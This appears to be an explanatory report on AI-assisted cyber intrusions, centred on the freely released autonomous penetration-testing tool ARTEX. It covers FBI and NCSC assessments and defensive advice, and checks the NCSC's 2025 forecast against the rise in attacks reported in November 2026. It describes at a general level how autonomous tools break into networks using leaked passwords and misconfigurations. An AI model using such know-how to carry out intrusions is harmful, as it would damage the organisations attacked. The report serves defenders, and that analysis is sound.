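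The two agencies agreed that ARTEX is noisy, meaning it generates a lot of traffic that defenders can spot. The NCSC saw this as an advantage for defenders, though it warned that later tools might be quieter. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the FBI was more worried that the attack would be over before defenders could respond. The noise may help a company whose staff watch for alerts day and night, but a small firm that checks its alerts the next morning may find that the intruder gained control in under three hours.

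Both also advised organisations to secure systems open to the internet and to limit how many requests an account or program can make. The NCSC suggested planting false passwords and other decoys where no legitimate user would go, to give early warning and waste the agent's attempts. By 1 December, the FBI had started a 90-day campaign called Countershift to help organisations defend themselves against fast AI-assisted intrusions, according to Otto (2026), in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*.

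### The NCSC's forecasts and the "marked rise"

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, built on an assessment from January 2024. The May forecast uses words such as "likely" and "almost certainly" to mean fixed ranges of probability, so readers can compare its predictions with later events.

The NCSC's main prediction was that AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more efficient, and so increase the frequency and intensity of attacks. It thought it highly likely that this would happen through improvements to existing methods rather than new kinds of attack. In November 2026, it reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, all against familiar weaknesses, which fits the forecast well.

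The size of the rise is unclear. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which relays a TechCrunch article, mentions several incidents since September involving autonomous penetration-testing tools. These incidents led to break-ins and disrupted the victims' work. An increase from none to several would be sharp, but the incidents might still be a small share of all attacks.

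The NCSC's annual figures don't settle this because they cover the year to 31 August 2026, which ended just before the rise began. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks in that year, helped with 337 of them and rated 80 as nationally significant. The figures will be most useful as a baseline for the next report.

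Better recognition may also explain some of the rise. Investigators knew what to look for once security firms published descriptions of ARTEX in October, and noisy tools are easier to identify. Better recognition can't explain the whole rise, because ARTEX was not public before July. The evidence on ARTEX is stronger than the ransomware surveys, because the tool leaves traces that investigators can recognise and some attackers left their records exposed.

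The NCSC's forecast was less accurate about which weaknesses attackers would use. The NCSC expected the most significant development to come from AI that helps find and exploit flaws in software or its configuration, and it was almost certain that AI would help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities in systems their owners had not updated. The attacks it reported in November mostly depended on leaked passwords, bad configurations and forgotten systems. UA.News reports that they did not use known vulnerabilities that had not been fixed. But the forecast runs to 2027, and Google had already found a criminal using a new exploit that it believed AI had helped develop.

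The forecast also expected skilled criminals to misuse commercial AI penetration-testing tools and rent them out, giving beginners some help "from a low base". Attackers did adopt penetration-testing tools, but they didn't need to rent ARTEX because its developer had released it for free. Free copies may spread faster than a rented service, and police can't stop them by arresting a seller.

In May 2025, the NCSC thought attackers were unlikely to develop fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027, and expected skilled people to remain involved. ARTEX comes closest to contradicting that prediction. Microsoft wrote that it can run a test from exploring a network to removing data with "little needed human interaction". But that describes what the program is built to do, not how often Storm-0940's hackers intervened. An automated search for leaked passwords also probably isn't what the NCSC meant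 by an advanced attack.
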